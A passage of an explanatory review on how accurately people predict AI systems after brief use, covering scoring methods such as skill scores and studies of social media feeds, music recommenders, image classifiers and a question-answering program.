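# How Accurately People Predict an AI's Behavior After Brief Interaction

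## What it means to predict an AI system, and how studies score it

People who use an AI system form expectations about it, such as which questions a chatbot will get right, what a feed will show next, or when a car's driver assistance will hand back control. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tested how accurate these expectations are, often after only brief exposure to the system. Accuracy matters for safety because users are often the only people who can notice that a system is misbehaving, and they can notice only if they expected it to behave differently.

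In one such test, run in January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023) gave 203 online workers in the United States 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, workers estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many someone else had. The "someone else" was another person for half the workers and an "AI system" for the other half. The AI system was one of several language-model set-ups of the time (variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT). Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each set, and the rest never did. Workers could earn a bonus of up to $2 for estimating the other party's score accurately.

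To write down a number for the AI, a worker needs some idea of what it is good at. Researchers call this a mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of a system that they use to explain it and predict what it will do. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, adds that people build this picture through interaction, starting from what they already knew or expected. It is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

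### Knowing how it works and knowing what it will do

A mental model can include functional knowledge, which is knowing what the system does and how to use it, and structural knowledge, which is knowing how it works inside. A commuter may know that a map app nearly always routes drivers onto the motorway without having heard of a route-finding algorithm, and an engineer who could write the algorithm may have no idea which road the app will suggest on a Friday evening.

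Understanding how an AI system works does not always help people supervise it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter using one, a modified version of the open-source tool CoAuthor. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. In one part of the design, some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers expected the second group to supervise the assistant better. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions that group accepted contained planted mistakes, against 22% in the other group. In the full experiment, people who had seen how the assistant works understood it better and rated it easier to use, but they tended to accept more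 of the flawed suggestions and handed in letters with more errors.

Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, in which people who feel they understand a tool rely on it more. Another explanation is possible, because the experimenters introduced the mistakes themselves. Knowing how language models work would not have led anyone to expect those mistakes, and participants who had gathered that such models write fluent English might reasonably have stopped looking for misspellings. Under either explanation, accurately understanding how the model worked did not help these participants catch this system's errors.

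### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

"Predicting an AI" can mean at least three things. A person may predict what the system will answer or do. They may predict whether its output will be correct. Or they may decide whether to rely on the output, check it, or do the job without it.

A person can predict what a system will do without being able to judge whether it is right, and the reverse is also possible. In a hypothetical office, a mail filter quarantines every message that has an attachment and comes from a new sender, and lets everything else through. Maria has noticed this rule and can say where the filter will put any message, so her predictive accuracy (the share of a system's outputs that a person predicts correctly before seeing them) is 100%. But she knows nothing about fraud, so she can't tell when the filter is wrong. Her colleague on the security desk recognizes fraud at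 sight, so once he sees where a message went, he knows whether the filter was right. He has never noticed the rule, though, and could not have predicted where the message would go.

Whether people rely on a system depends on how long checks and errors take, as well as on how often they expect errors. If a misfiled message takes an hour to put right, and asking the security desk takes three minutes and settles the question, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%. If the filter misfiles one message in five, Maria should ask every time, and she will do so whether she thinks the error rate is 10% or 60%. Both beliefs lead her to the right decision, though 60% is far too high. In general, if a check takes *c* minutes and an error takes *L* minutes to fix, a sensible person relies on the system when their estimated chance of error is below *c*/*L*. An observer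 who sees only the decision can tell only whether the estimate was above or below that threshold.

The trivia experiment is a coarse version of the second task. Workers estimated how many of the 12 questions the AI would get right, but not which ones. A worker who correctly estimates 9 may not know which three the AI will get wrong. For someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer, knowing which questions the AI gets wrong is more useful than knowing how many. Researchers call the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong its error boundary.

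Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, used people's reliance on a system to infer how well they could tell where it was likely to be wrong. Participants answered questions about information in a foreign language, using translations of varying quality. They could either accept a speech translation system's output or ask for a professional re-translation. They got better with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language, mainly by learning to spot surface-level signs of error. This is encouraging, but it is partly a different skill from prediction in the strict sense. People can spot a garbled sentence only after the system produces it, whereas a prediction comes before the output. A fluent mistranslation may also show no surface sign of error.

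### Baselines and the skill score

A percentage of correct predictions means little until one knows what a person could have scored without understanding anything. That figure is the baseline: the accuracy reachable by guessing, or by always giving the same simple answer. The skill score then expresses what a person achieved above the baseline as a share of what they could have achieved:

skill score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

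Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. Someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 90%. Someone who scores 92% has gained 2 of the 10 points available above that baseline, which is a skill score of 0.2. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the same 92% would give a skill score of (0.92 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.8. Someone who scores 85% on the first system has a skill score of −0.5, which is worse than always predicting "right".

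People can also score well at predicting outputs without understanding the system. If a game agent has four possible moves and makes one of them 70% of the time, always predicting that move scores 70%, while random guessing would score 25%. Similarly, if a classifier sorts photographs of cats and dogs with 95% accuracy, a person who just names the animal in each picture predicts its output 95% of the time without knowing anything about classifiers. Understanding this classifier can only improve the person's predictions on the remaining 5%.

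People's skill at predicting an AI system becomes harder to measure as the system improves. On 100 test items, luck alone moves a score near 90% by about 3 points in either direction, so when a system is right 90% of the time, a participant who scores 92% can hardly be distinguished from one who always predicts "right". Reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 900 items, more than most volunteers will complete. Experimenters can pool many participants, or they can choose test items so that the system is wrong on half of them, which lowers the score for always predicting "right" to 50%. But the second method penalizes participants who have correctly learned that the system is usually right, and their scores no longer show how well they would predict it in ordinary use.

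Even a skill score can treat missed errors and false alarms alike. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. One person flags two of the errors and raises no false alarms, while another flags six of the errors and four outputs that were fine. Each makes eight mistakes, so each has an accuracy of 92% and a skill score of 0.2, but the second person caught three times as many errors. To judge whether users would notice misbehavior, a reader needs separate figures for errors caught and false alarms.

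All-or-nothing scoring also gives the same zero to a person who predicts an agent's second-ranked move and a person who predicts a move it would never make. Hamid (2025) reports using a finer-grained technique called Loss in Value with 69 people who worked with two versions of an AI agent that explained itself. The aim was to find out which people the explanations failed to help and in which situations, details that an average over everyone would not show.

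### What it takes to measure learning

To measure how fast people learn to predict a system, a study needs a learning curve, which plots accuracy against experience. The same people have to make repeated predictions and get feedback by then seeing what the system did. The test items have to be new each time, since a person who sees the same question twice may remember the answer. The system should also stay the same throughout, or the curve will mix people's learning with changes in the system.

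The trivia experiment meets these conditions, and its no-feedback group shows what people expect at the start. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental models people hold before any experience of an AI, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from the ones they hold afterwards. Kelly and colleagues' no-feedback workers stayed close to the first kind. On average, they guessed that the AI had answered 3.0 more questions out of 12 correctly than they had, while those assessing another person guessed a difference of only 0.8 in that person's favor. With feedback, estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

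Estimates that change slowly can still be inaccurate. Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems whose scores matched those of the human counterparts topic by topic, yet after all 16 sets, workers still estimated the high-scoring AI's score at about 0.6 questions above that of the equally high-scoring human. Workers made most of their adjustment within the first 48 to 72 of the 192 questions, but they kept a small part of their prior belief despite the evidence against it.

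### Why other measures are weaker evidence

Many studies measure questionnaire answers, trust ratings, or performance with the system's help instead of predictions, and any of these can rise while predictive accuracy stays the same. A questionnaire about the mechanism tests structural knowledge, which did not improve the letter writers' proofreading. Trust is an attitude, and a person can trust a system for bad reasons. Performance depends on knowledge of the task as well as knowledge of the system. In the translation study, people who knew some of the foreign language did better, and part of that advantage must have come from knowing the language.

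Some researchers still defend performance as a measure. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues that used performance to indicate how accurate a mental model is, and argues that records of play can reveal what players believe about an AI beyond what they consciously report. That seems right, because actions are harder to fake than statements, but quite different beliefs can lead to the same action, as Maria's case shows.

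The field has long lacked agreed methods. In 2018, *Metrics for Explainable AI* defined a mental model as "basically a user's understanding of the AI system" and called for a methodology to elicit it. A survey from the same year, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, lists methods such as interviews, thinking aloud, asking people for their own explanations, and measuring how accurately they predict the machine's output. One study it describes measured both prediction accuracy and the length of the explanations people wrote.

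*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies that elicit people's mental models of AI systems. Some of the studies evaluate how well people understand one particular system. Others elicit lay theories about a whole class of systems, and it is hard to see what predictive accuracy would be measured against in those studies. The reviewers also found that the division into functional and structural knowledge no longer covers everything researchers look for, since some studies assume that people understand AI by analogy with something else, or as a kind of person. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues note that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with related ideas such as folk theories and sensemaking, which makes it less clear what a given study is about.

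The LMU review's third finding, and the most important for comparing results, is that the kind of system and the habits of a research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did. This was particularly true in work on predictive and explainable AI and on automated or driver-assist vehicles. If drivers seem to understand their cars worse than other people understand a classifier, some of the difference may come from what researchers asked each group. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods into four families: researchers' questions, such as interviews; participants' own talk, as when they think aloud or teach the system to someone else; structured judgments, such as prediction tests and comprehension scales; and things participants make, such as drawings or sorted cards. Each family rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes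 the results difficult to compare.

Prediction tests can also miss false beliefs. In one of the workshop paper's examples, a programmer wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list that tells version-control software which files to leave out. This belief may lead the programmer to send sensitive data to an outside company. The programmer still predicts correctly on every task where the agent has no reason to open those files, and so would get full marks on a test made up of ordinary tasks, though an interviewer might hear about the false belief in five minutes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, saw promise in having people predict what the AI will determine and then interviewing them.

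## Social media feeds and music recommenders

A social media feed is a stream of posts selected and ordered by an algorithm. Many people see more output from these algorithms than from any other AI system. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. This exposure may still teach users little about the algorithm, because they hardly ever see what it left out and don't make predictions and check them.

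Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested what people can learn from a feed. They built 25 ranking algorithms and gave each of 1,250 online workers in the United States one of them to figure out. The feeds showed political posts from Twitter/X with their dates and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. Each session took about 20 minutes.

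Participants first studied a ranked feed for at least a minute. It contained six posts from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and a banner warned that a real feed would probably never show the lower ones. Participants could add more posts, eight at a time. They then answered ten practice questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The test had 30 more questions of the same kind without feedback, so guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did.

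### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

The experiment tested a theory about which algorithms people can predict. To predict an algorithm, a person has to notice what it responds to, hold that in mind as an idea, and apply the idea to new cases. Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each step. An algorithm is *available* if the idea behind it comes to mind easily when people see its output. It is *compact* if people can think of what it does as one idea. It is *aligned* if people applying that idea would reach the same results as the algorithm. (This sense of "aligned" is unrelated to whether an AI shares human values.) According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions.

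Sorting posts by number of likes meets all three. The researchers judged that the same is true of sorting them by writing quality as scored by GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Nobody doing the experiment could follow the computation inside GPT-4o, but they only needed a rough idea of what good writing looks like, which most people have.

One of the other algorithms ranked a post higher the more odd digits appeared in its counts of likes, views and so on. This rule is a single idea that anyone who knows it can apply exactly, but almost nobody would think of it, so the algorithm isn't available. Another ranked well-written posts higher on one side of the median number of likes and badly written posts higher on the other. Likes and writing quality are both familiar, but this combination of them isn't a single idea, so the algorithm isn't compact. A third sorted posts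 by likes and then swapped some at random, which makes it available and compact but not aligned.

Participants were 85% accurate at predicting the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate at predicting the other twenty, which correspond to skill scores of 0.70 and 0.08. The groups did not overlap, since accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty. Technical complexity mattered much less. Participants did well with GPT-4o's quality scores and with Perspective API, a machine-learning service that rates how toxic a text is, but poorly with an algorithm that just counted first-person pronouns.

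Only the combination of all three conditions had a statistically significant effect, but this does not show that single conditions have no effect. Estimated accuracy was about 58% for an algorithm that is aligned but neither available nor compact, with a margin of error from slightly below chance to nearly 70%. For an algorithm that meets none of the conditions, it was 48%.

The 50% baseline also doesn't account for what people would have guessed without seeing any feed. Someone who assumes that popular posts go to the top would get the likes algorithm right immediately, and participants predicted that algorithm significantly better than the other four in its group. The study had no control group that skipped the feed and the practice, so it can't separate what people learned from what they already assumed. Prior assumptions are less likely to explain the toxicity result, since few people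 would guess in advance that a feed puts its most toxic posts first.

### Right predictions from wrong theories

Two of the researchers compared every participant's description with the actual algorithm. Only 133 of the 1,250 had a theory that matched it closely or completely. Of these, 125 were among the roughly 250 people who had one of the five predictable algorithms, and 8 were among the roughly 1,000 others. (The paper gives the first share as 61%, but by its own counts it is about half.)

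People whose theory matched completely scored 97.5%, those whose theory matched closely scored 90%, and those whose theory was entirely wrong averaged 55%. So people had more trouble finding the right theory than applying it.

People with a predictable algorithm averaged 85%, even though about half of them never worked out how it ranked posts. If those who did work it out scored between 90% and 97.5%, the rest must have averaged between about 72% and 80%. They managed this because different features of a post tend to be correlated. In the likes condition, someone who believed the feed ranked by retweets, replies or views would have been right on every pair of posts. In the writing-quality condition, always choosing the less toxic post would have scored 85%.

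Some successful theories were wrong about the algorithm but happened to fit the particular posts. Two people got nearly every question right by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns. Another scored 87% by always picking the shorter post, when the real algorithm used a formula combining likes, retweets and views.

A good substitute theory helps only if people find it. For that same formula, a rule based on retweets alone would have predicted 82% of pairs correctly, about as good as the results for the predictable algorithms. Participants as a group were far less accurate. One possible reason is that the formula subtracts retweets, while people expect popular posts to rise.

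A user with a wrong theory of an algorithm can still predict it well, which is a problem for anyone relying on users to notice misbehavior. Suppose a feed ranks posts by likes, but a user believes it ranks them by retweets and predicts it perfectly for months. Then a campaign buys a large number of retweets for its posts, but no likes. The user expects those posts at the top, doesn't see them, and concludes that the platform is suppressing them, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. If the platform had instead switched from likes to retweets, the same user would not have noticed.

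Participants in the experiment mostly based their wrong theories on whatever was prominent on the screen. Among people whose algorithm ignored engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44% thought it played a part, and 19% wrongly included the time of posting. Just over half of all participants settled for a theory with a single feature.

Others ended up with long lists of features. More than 50 people described adding features during practice after a wrong answer contradicted a simpler theory. One of them started with posting time, added engagement after a few mistakes, and then wondered about political content. Few people with such a list could say how the features combined. A theory like "some mix of views, retweets, date and whether the post mentions Trump" predicts very little because it can explain nearly any ranking after the fact.

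A wrong answer can also lead people to abandon a good idea. One participant's algorithm favored factual-sounding posts but made random errors. The participant first thought the feed separated news from opinion, which was close to the truth, but then dropped the idea and finished with no theory.

Popowski and colleagues coded participants' accounts for how quickly they settled on a theory and how often they changed it, but the only figure they report is that about 50 people added features. They also don't report accuracy for each question, so their results don't include a learning curve. The experiment does show that when the idea behind an algorithm is familiar, about half of people need no more than a short look at a feed and ten practice questions to identify it.

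### How much of this carries over to real feeds

The researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions. They published the design and hypothesis in advance and give a reason for every classification, but their judgments can be disputed. For example, one algorithm ranked posts by how much they mentioned time. The researchers classed it as unavailable, but people predicted it with slightly more than 60% accuracy, so the idea may have occurred to some of them. The researchers suggest more independent measures, such as showing people a feed and counting how many name the right feature. A study that classified algorithms that way before testing them would be much stronger evidence.

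I think the clean gap between 61.6% and 79.6% is also partly due to which algorithms were tested. In an earlier round with 12 algorithms, people beat chance on one that divided likes by views, which Popowski and colleagues had classed as not compact. The researchers found that many of the successful participants had used correlated features, and accuracy fell in a follow-up with posts chosen to remove those correlations. They then left this algorithm out of the final study, partly because an algorithm with two features was a gray area for compactness. Their explanation is plausible, and they report all of this openly. Still, the final study mostly compares clearly compact algorithms with clearly non-compact ones, and the researchers say that real algorithms lie on a spectrum. A larger set with more borderline algorithms might well produce accuracies between the two figures.

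The alignment condition is also partly true by construction. If an algorithm swaps posts at random, even someone who knows exactly how it works will mispredict the swapped ones.

Real feeds are harder to predict than the experimental ones. Participants could see low-ranked posts next to high-ranked ones, whereas a Facebook or TikTok user has to infer what is missing. Each test question compared a post from the top eighth with one from the bottom eighth, and closer pairs would surely have been harder. The algorithms stayed the same throughout, and every post was about politics, which made differences in tone stand out. Popowski and colleagues expect people to do worse on most real feeds, because "engagement" on a real platform is a weighted mix of many signals and users don't know the weights.

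Real feeds are also personalized, which the researchers suggest could make them easier to predict, since "it picks what I like" is a simple and familiar idea. The TikTok histories give some reason to doubt this. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content and found that, of the five groups where a user spent the most time, about four changed from one day to the next. A user who knew exactly what they had enjoyed one day would still have had trouble predicting the next day's videos.

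### Five days with a music recommender

People might do better with a system they use for days than with one they use for twenty minutes. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people AuPair, an internet radio the researchers had built on a commercial playlist service. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then steer it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with one ("too mellow"), or telling the station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music.

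Everyone got a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the AuPair radio. About half got another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where its descriptions of the music came from. Participants then used AuPair at home, and the researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and set up at least three stations before returning on the fifth day.

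On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and participants chose which of four actions would best achieve it. A correct answer earned 1 to 4 points, depending on how many options the participant had been able to rule out, and a wrong answer lost the same number, so totals could range from −24 to +24. Choosing the best action requires some idea of how the system will respond, though participants did not have to predict which song would come next.

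The group with the longer tutorial scored significantly higher on the first day and was still ahead on the fifth. This lead was partly to be expected, because the researchers had built the extra lesson around the same controls that the questions covered. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using the radio did not noticeably improve people's understanding of it. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small gain but would probably have detected a large one.

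People without the extra lesson still became more confident that they understood the system. On the first day, they rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had the lesson. By the fifth day, their rating had risen to 5.25, about equal to the other group's. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that these users had convinced themselves that they were right. A platform that asked users whether they understood the recommender could therefore have mistaken their growing confidence for better understanding.

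The radio gave people little to learn from. It didn't explain its choices, and if a better song came on after someone asked for "more energetic" music, they couldn't tell whether the request had caused it or the song would have played anyway. Participants in the feed experiment learned after every practice question whether they had been right, but AuPair's users never found out whether their ideas about it were correct, and the researchers didn't tell them how they had done on the questions.

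People can quickly learn how good a recommender is. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants used song recommenders of differing accuracy without being told how accurate each one was. Their trust matched the differences in accuracy within the first ten trials and stayed about the same after that. But after five days with AuPair, people still had not worked out why a recommender misses their taste or what would fix it.

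### What users believe about their own feeds

Some users don't know that there is an algorithm to predict. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each one whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five didn't know that Facebook left any posts out. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or not logged in often enough.

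The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had displayed. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post, and others believed that a friend had chosen not to share things with them. These users had noticed a real effect of the algorithm but attributed it to their friends, so they would not have thought to complain to Facebook.

Years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filtering, but people who knew checked Facebook 27 times a day on average, against 7 for those who didn't. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reached. Eslami and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, learning about an algorithm takes active engagement. For some of their measures, knowing about the filtering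 could also lead to more activity, since people who know that a feed is filtered have more reason to adjust its settings. But 12 of the 15 who knew said that they had compared how much they saw from different friends, which is a rough form of the feedback that AuPair's users lacked.

More people have probably heard of feed algorithms since then, but they may not understand them. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey (reported in Fortune, 2018), 53% of adult Facebook users in the United States said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Only 14% said they understood it very well. The AuPair study gives reason to be cautious about such self-ratings.

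Users who know about the algorithm come up with their own explanations for what it does, which researchers call folk theories. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought their feeds depended on what they had interacted with most, or on their search history. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), some participants saw the feed as a mirror of who they were, and some thought it exploited their interactions. Such theories affect what people do. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) describes nine participants who tried to "train" their recommenders by deliberately changing what they clicked on, and four who avoided interacting so that they wouldn't leave traces.

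Interviews like these record what people believe but can't show whether it is true. Masood and colleagues tested a common belief from earlier research, that liking or sharing a video immediately brings more videos like it. Using TikTok histories that people had donated around 2023 and 2024, they compared the content of each liked video with the videos just before and after it. If the belief were right, the later videos should have been more similar to the liked one than the earlier ones were. Across more than 83,000 likes, they were slightly less similar, and the same was true for shares.

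This is good evidence against a strong, immediate effect, but it doesn't show that likes do nothing. People may tend to press "like" in the middle of a run of similar videos, and when the run ends, the next videos will be less similar regardless of the like. Measuring the effect of a like would require comparing two accounts with the same history and a like from only one of them.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, but tested watching, skipping and the "Not Interested" button instead of likes. They set up TikTok accounts that watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped everything else. They then copied each account's history into several new accounts and had the copies behave differently. Over the next 200 videos, skipping the topic reduced how much of it appeared, and pressing "Not Interested"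 usually reduced it more. So users are generally right that they can train their feed, even if likes don't have the quick effect many expect.

The "Not Interested" button is hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Users in earlier studies also complained that it doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues found that when accounts that had been rejecting a topic started watching it again, many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. This could explain the complaints, since a person who presses the button for a week and later watches a few cooking videos may see the topic return and decide that the button never worked.

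## Image classifiers and advisers that err in patterns

AuPair's users went five days without learning whether their ideas about the radio were right. An experimenter using an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, can show people the classifier's actual answer after each prediction and see whether they improve.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, had 149 online workers predict the answers of a classifier that judged whether a photograph was about baseball. Most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. For each photograph, workers said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, rated their confidence, and then saw the classifier's answer. They worked through three blocks of 20 photographs, and the 35% of workers who did best on the last block earned a $5 bonus.

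The classifier was normally right more than 90% of the time, but the researchers picked the pictures so that it was right on exactly 14 of the 20 in each block. It missed three baseball pictures and mistook three other pictures for baseball. A worker who always predicted that the classifier would be right would therefore score 14.

One group saw only the picture in question. From the second block on, another group also saw the four pictures most similar to it by the classifier's internal measurements.

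| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Final skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 | −0.20 |
| With similar pictures in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| Always predicting "right" | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

In the last block, the picture-only group was 64% accurate against a baseline of 70%, which gives (0.64 − 0.70) / 0.30 = −0.20. Even after 40 rounds of feedback, these workers would have been more accurate if they had ignored the classifier and named what was in the picture.

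### How people can learn and still lose to a trivial rule

Compared with always predicting "right", a worker who predicts an error gains a point if the classifier errs and loses a point if it doesn't. Predicting an error therefore raises the expected score only when an error is more likely than not. The classifier erred on just 30% of the pictures, so a worker needed a strong clue that it was wrong about a particular picture before predicting an error would help.

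Suppose a worker notices that the classifier has trouble with pictures that don't show a playing field. In a block of 20 pictures, the field is missing from four of the six that the classifier gets wrong and from five of the 14 that it gets right. The worker has noticed a real pattern, since a missing field is almost twice as common among the errors. But a worker who predicts an error on all nine pictures without a field scores 13, one point less than by predicting no errors at all, because only four of those nine predictions are right.

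Knowing only how often the classifier errs is even less useful. Someone who knows that each block has six errors, but not which pictures the classifier gets wrong, and picks six at random will score 11.6 on average. The workers scored only slightly higher than that in the first block.

A worker with a low score can still be good at catching errors. The worker in the example flags four of the six errors, while someone who always predicts "right" flags none. Glasgow and colleagues don't report how many errors the workers caught.

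How much the picture-only group learned is also unclear. Its average rose by 1.4 after the first block, but everyone saw the same pictures in that block, and those pictures may have been harder. The researchers varied the order of the other two blocks, so harder pictures can't explain why the average then fell by 0.6. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Mental Models of AI-Based Systems* (Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, 2019), people did not get better at predicting a classifier over several trials. According to Glasgow and colleagues, people tended to assume that it saw pictures as they did. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) also describes this tendency.

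Comments from the 2022 experiment suggest that workers differed a lot. One of the less successful workers wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." A more successful worker first expected the classifier to rely on bats and gloves, but decided after some feedback that the field and the uniforms mattered more.

### Better predictions, worse judgment

The group that saw four similar pictures seems to have predicted the category most common among them. This group predicted better than the picture-only group when most of the four belonged to the category that the classifier chose, and worse when few did. Counting the pictures in each category is a sensible strategy, but it doesn't require understanding why the classifier treats two pictures as similar.

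Seeing similar pictures also made people worse at recognizing baseball. In the first block, before this group had seen any similar pictures, 98.9% of their own classifications were correct. Their accuracy was lower in the later blocks, at 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the picture-only group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 44% of the people who saw it with similar pictures misclassified it, compared with 1% of those who saw it alone.

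The aid improved people's predictions by about one and a half pictures in 20, but it also raised their own error rate from about one picture in 90 to one in 14. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did. A more mundane explanation is that some of them answered for the whole set of five pictures instead of the one they were asked about. Either would be a problem for someone supervising a classifier, who has to know the right answer to recognize a wrong one.

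### When people can guess the mistakes in advance

Other researchers have found that people are much better at this. *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) used unedited photographs that many different classifiers get wrong. A classifier may mistake a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom. In five experiments, ordinary people could tell which photographs classifiers would get wrong and what the classifiers would mistake them for. They could still do this when the pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream.

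Some of the difference between this result and the baseball experiment comes from the scoring. In four of the five experiments, people chose between two alternatives, so the baseline was 50% instead of 70%. Suppose a clue is present in two-thirds of a classifier's errors and one-third of its correct answers. Someone who predicts an error only when the clue is present will be 67% accurate whether the classifier is right on 50% of the pictures or 70%, but their skill score will be 0.33 in the first case and −0.11 in the second.

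The pictures also differ. A straw umbrella looks like a broom, and Nartker and colleagues suggest that people can sense how hard a photograph is to classify. This helps people predict a classifier's errors if the classifier has trouble with the same things that confuse them. One baseball classifier's errors on ordinary sports photographs may not be on the photographs that people find confusing.

Two papers that disagree about stranger images support this reading. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at 48 images that a computer had generated to fool AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition network, into labeling them as things like a bagel or a pinwheel. For each image, they chose between the network's label and a label belonging to another of the images, and they often picked the network's. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* used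 its own fooling images, which looked like television static, and asked people which of three best matched the network's label. People did no better than chance. They can apparently anticipate a machine's mistake only when the picture contains some hint of the wrong answer.

### Learning the habits of a question-answering program

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested people before and after practice. Their system, nicknamed Vicki, answered questions about photographs by choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. It was right about 62% of the time on a standard test where people score 83%.

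Without any practice, 88 people predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly and were right 59.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 61.5% of the time. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, people scored 54% against a baseline of 50%. So people could anticipate Vicki's mistakes slightly, as Nartker and colleagues would expect, but like the baseball workers, they were right less often than if they had always predicted success. They were too optimistic, predicting success three-quarters of the time, and wrongly expected Vicki to be good at counting.

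In the practice experiment, each person got one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", and 100 photographs. After each of the first 50, some people saw how Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

People who had received feedback predicted Vicki's successes and failures with about 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. Always predicting success would have scored 58%, so the skill scores are 0.42 with feedback and 0.10 without. Other participants had to predict Vicki's exact answer. Feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%, while always giving Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so the skill score rose from −0.15 to 0.29. Each of these averages comes from only about 14 people, but a gain of 30 points is too large to be explained by a few unusually sharp participants.

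People predicting exact answers also seem to have learned quickly. They averaged 49% over the 50 practice photographs, close to their 51% on the test. If they had started at 21% and improved steadily, their practice average would have been around 36%. Most of the improvement must have come early, perhaps within the first ten photographs, although being able to scroll back through earlier feedback during practice would also have helped them.

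Another group practiced on sets of 4 to 16 photographs to which Vicki had given the same answer. This made the pattern easier to spot, and people guessed 69% of the answers correctly during practice. When they were then tested on single photographs, they guessed 42% correctly, less than the people who had practiced on single photographs. Making a system's patterns obvious in a demonstration may therefore leave people worse at predicting the next case.

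People learned much more about Vicki than about the baseball classifier partly because they saw more mistakes. Vicki failed on about 21 of 50 photographs, while the baseball workers had seen 12 errors, six of each kind, by the start of their last block. With Vicki, people also had just one question to think about. Probably more important, Vicki's answers followed patterns. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Asked what time it was, it gave answers like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and its counts depended on the general layout of the scene. People can notice patterns like these from a handful of examples. Nobody has described a comparable pattern in the baseball classifier, and there may not have been one that people could see.

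### An adviser with a known error boundary

These experiments differ in too many ways to show that the pattern of errors is what matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this directly by building an artificial adviser whose pattern of errors they could control.

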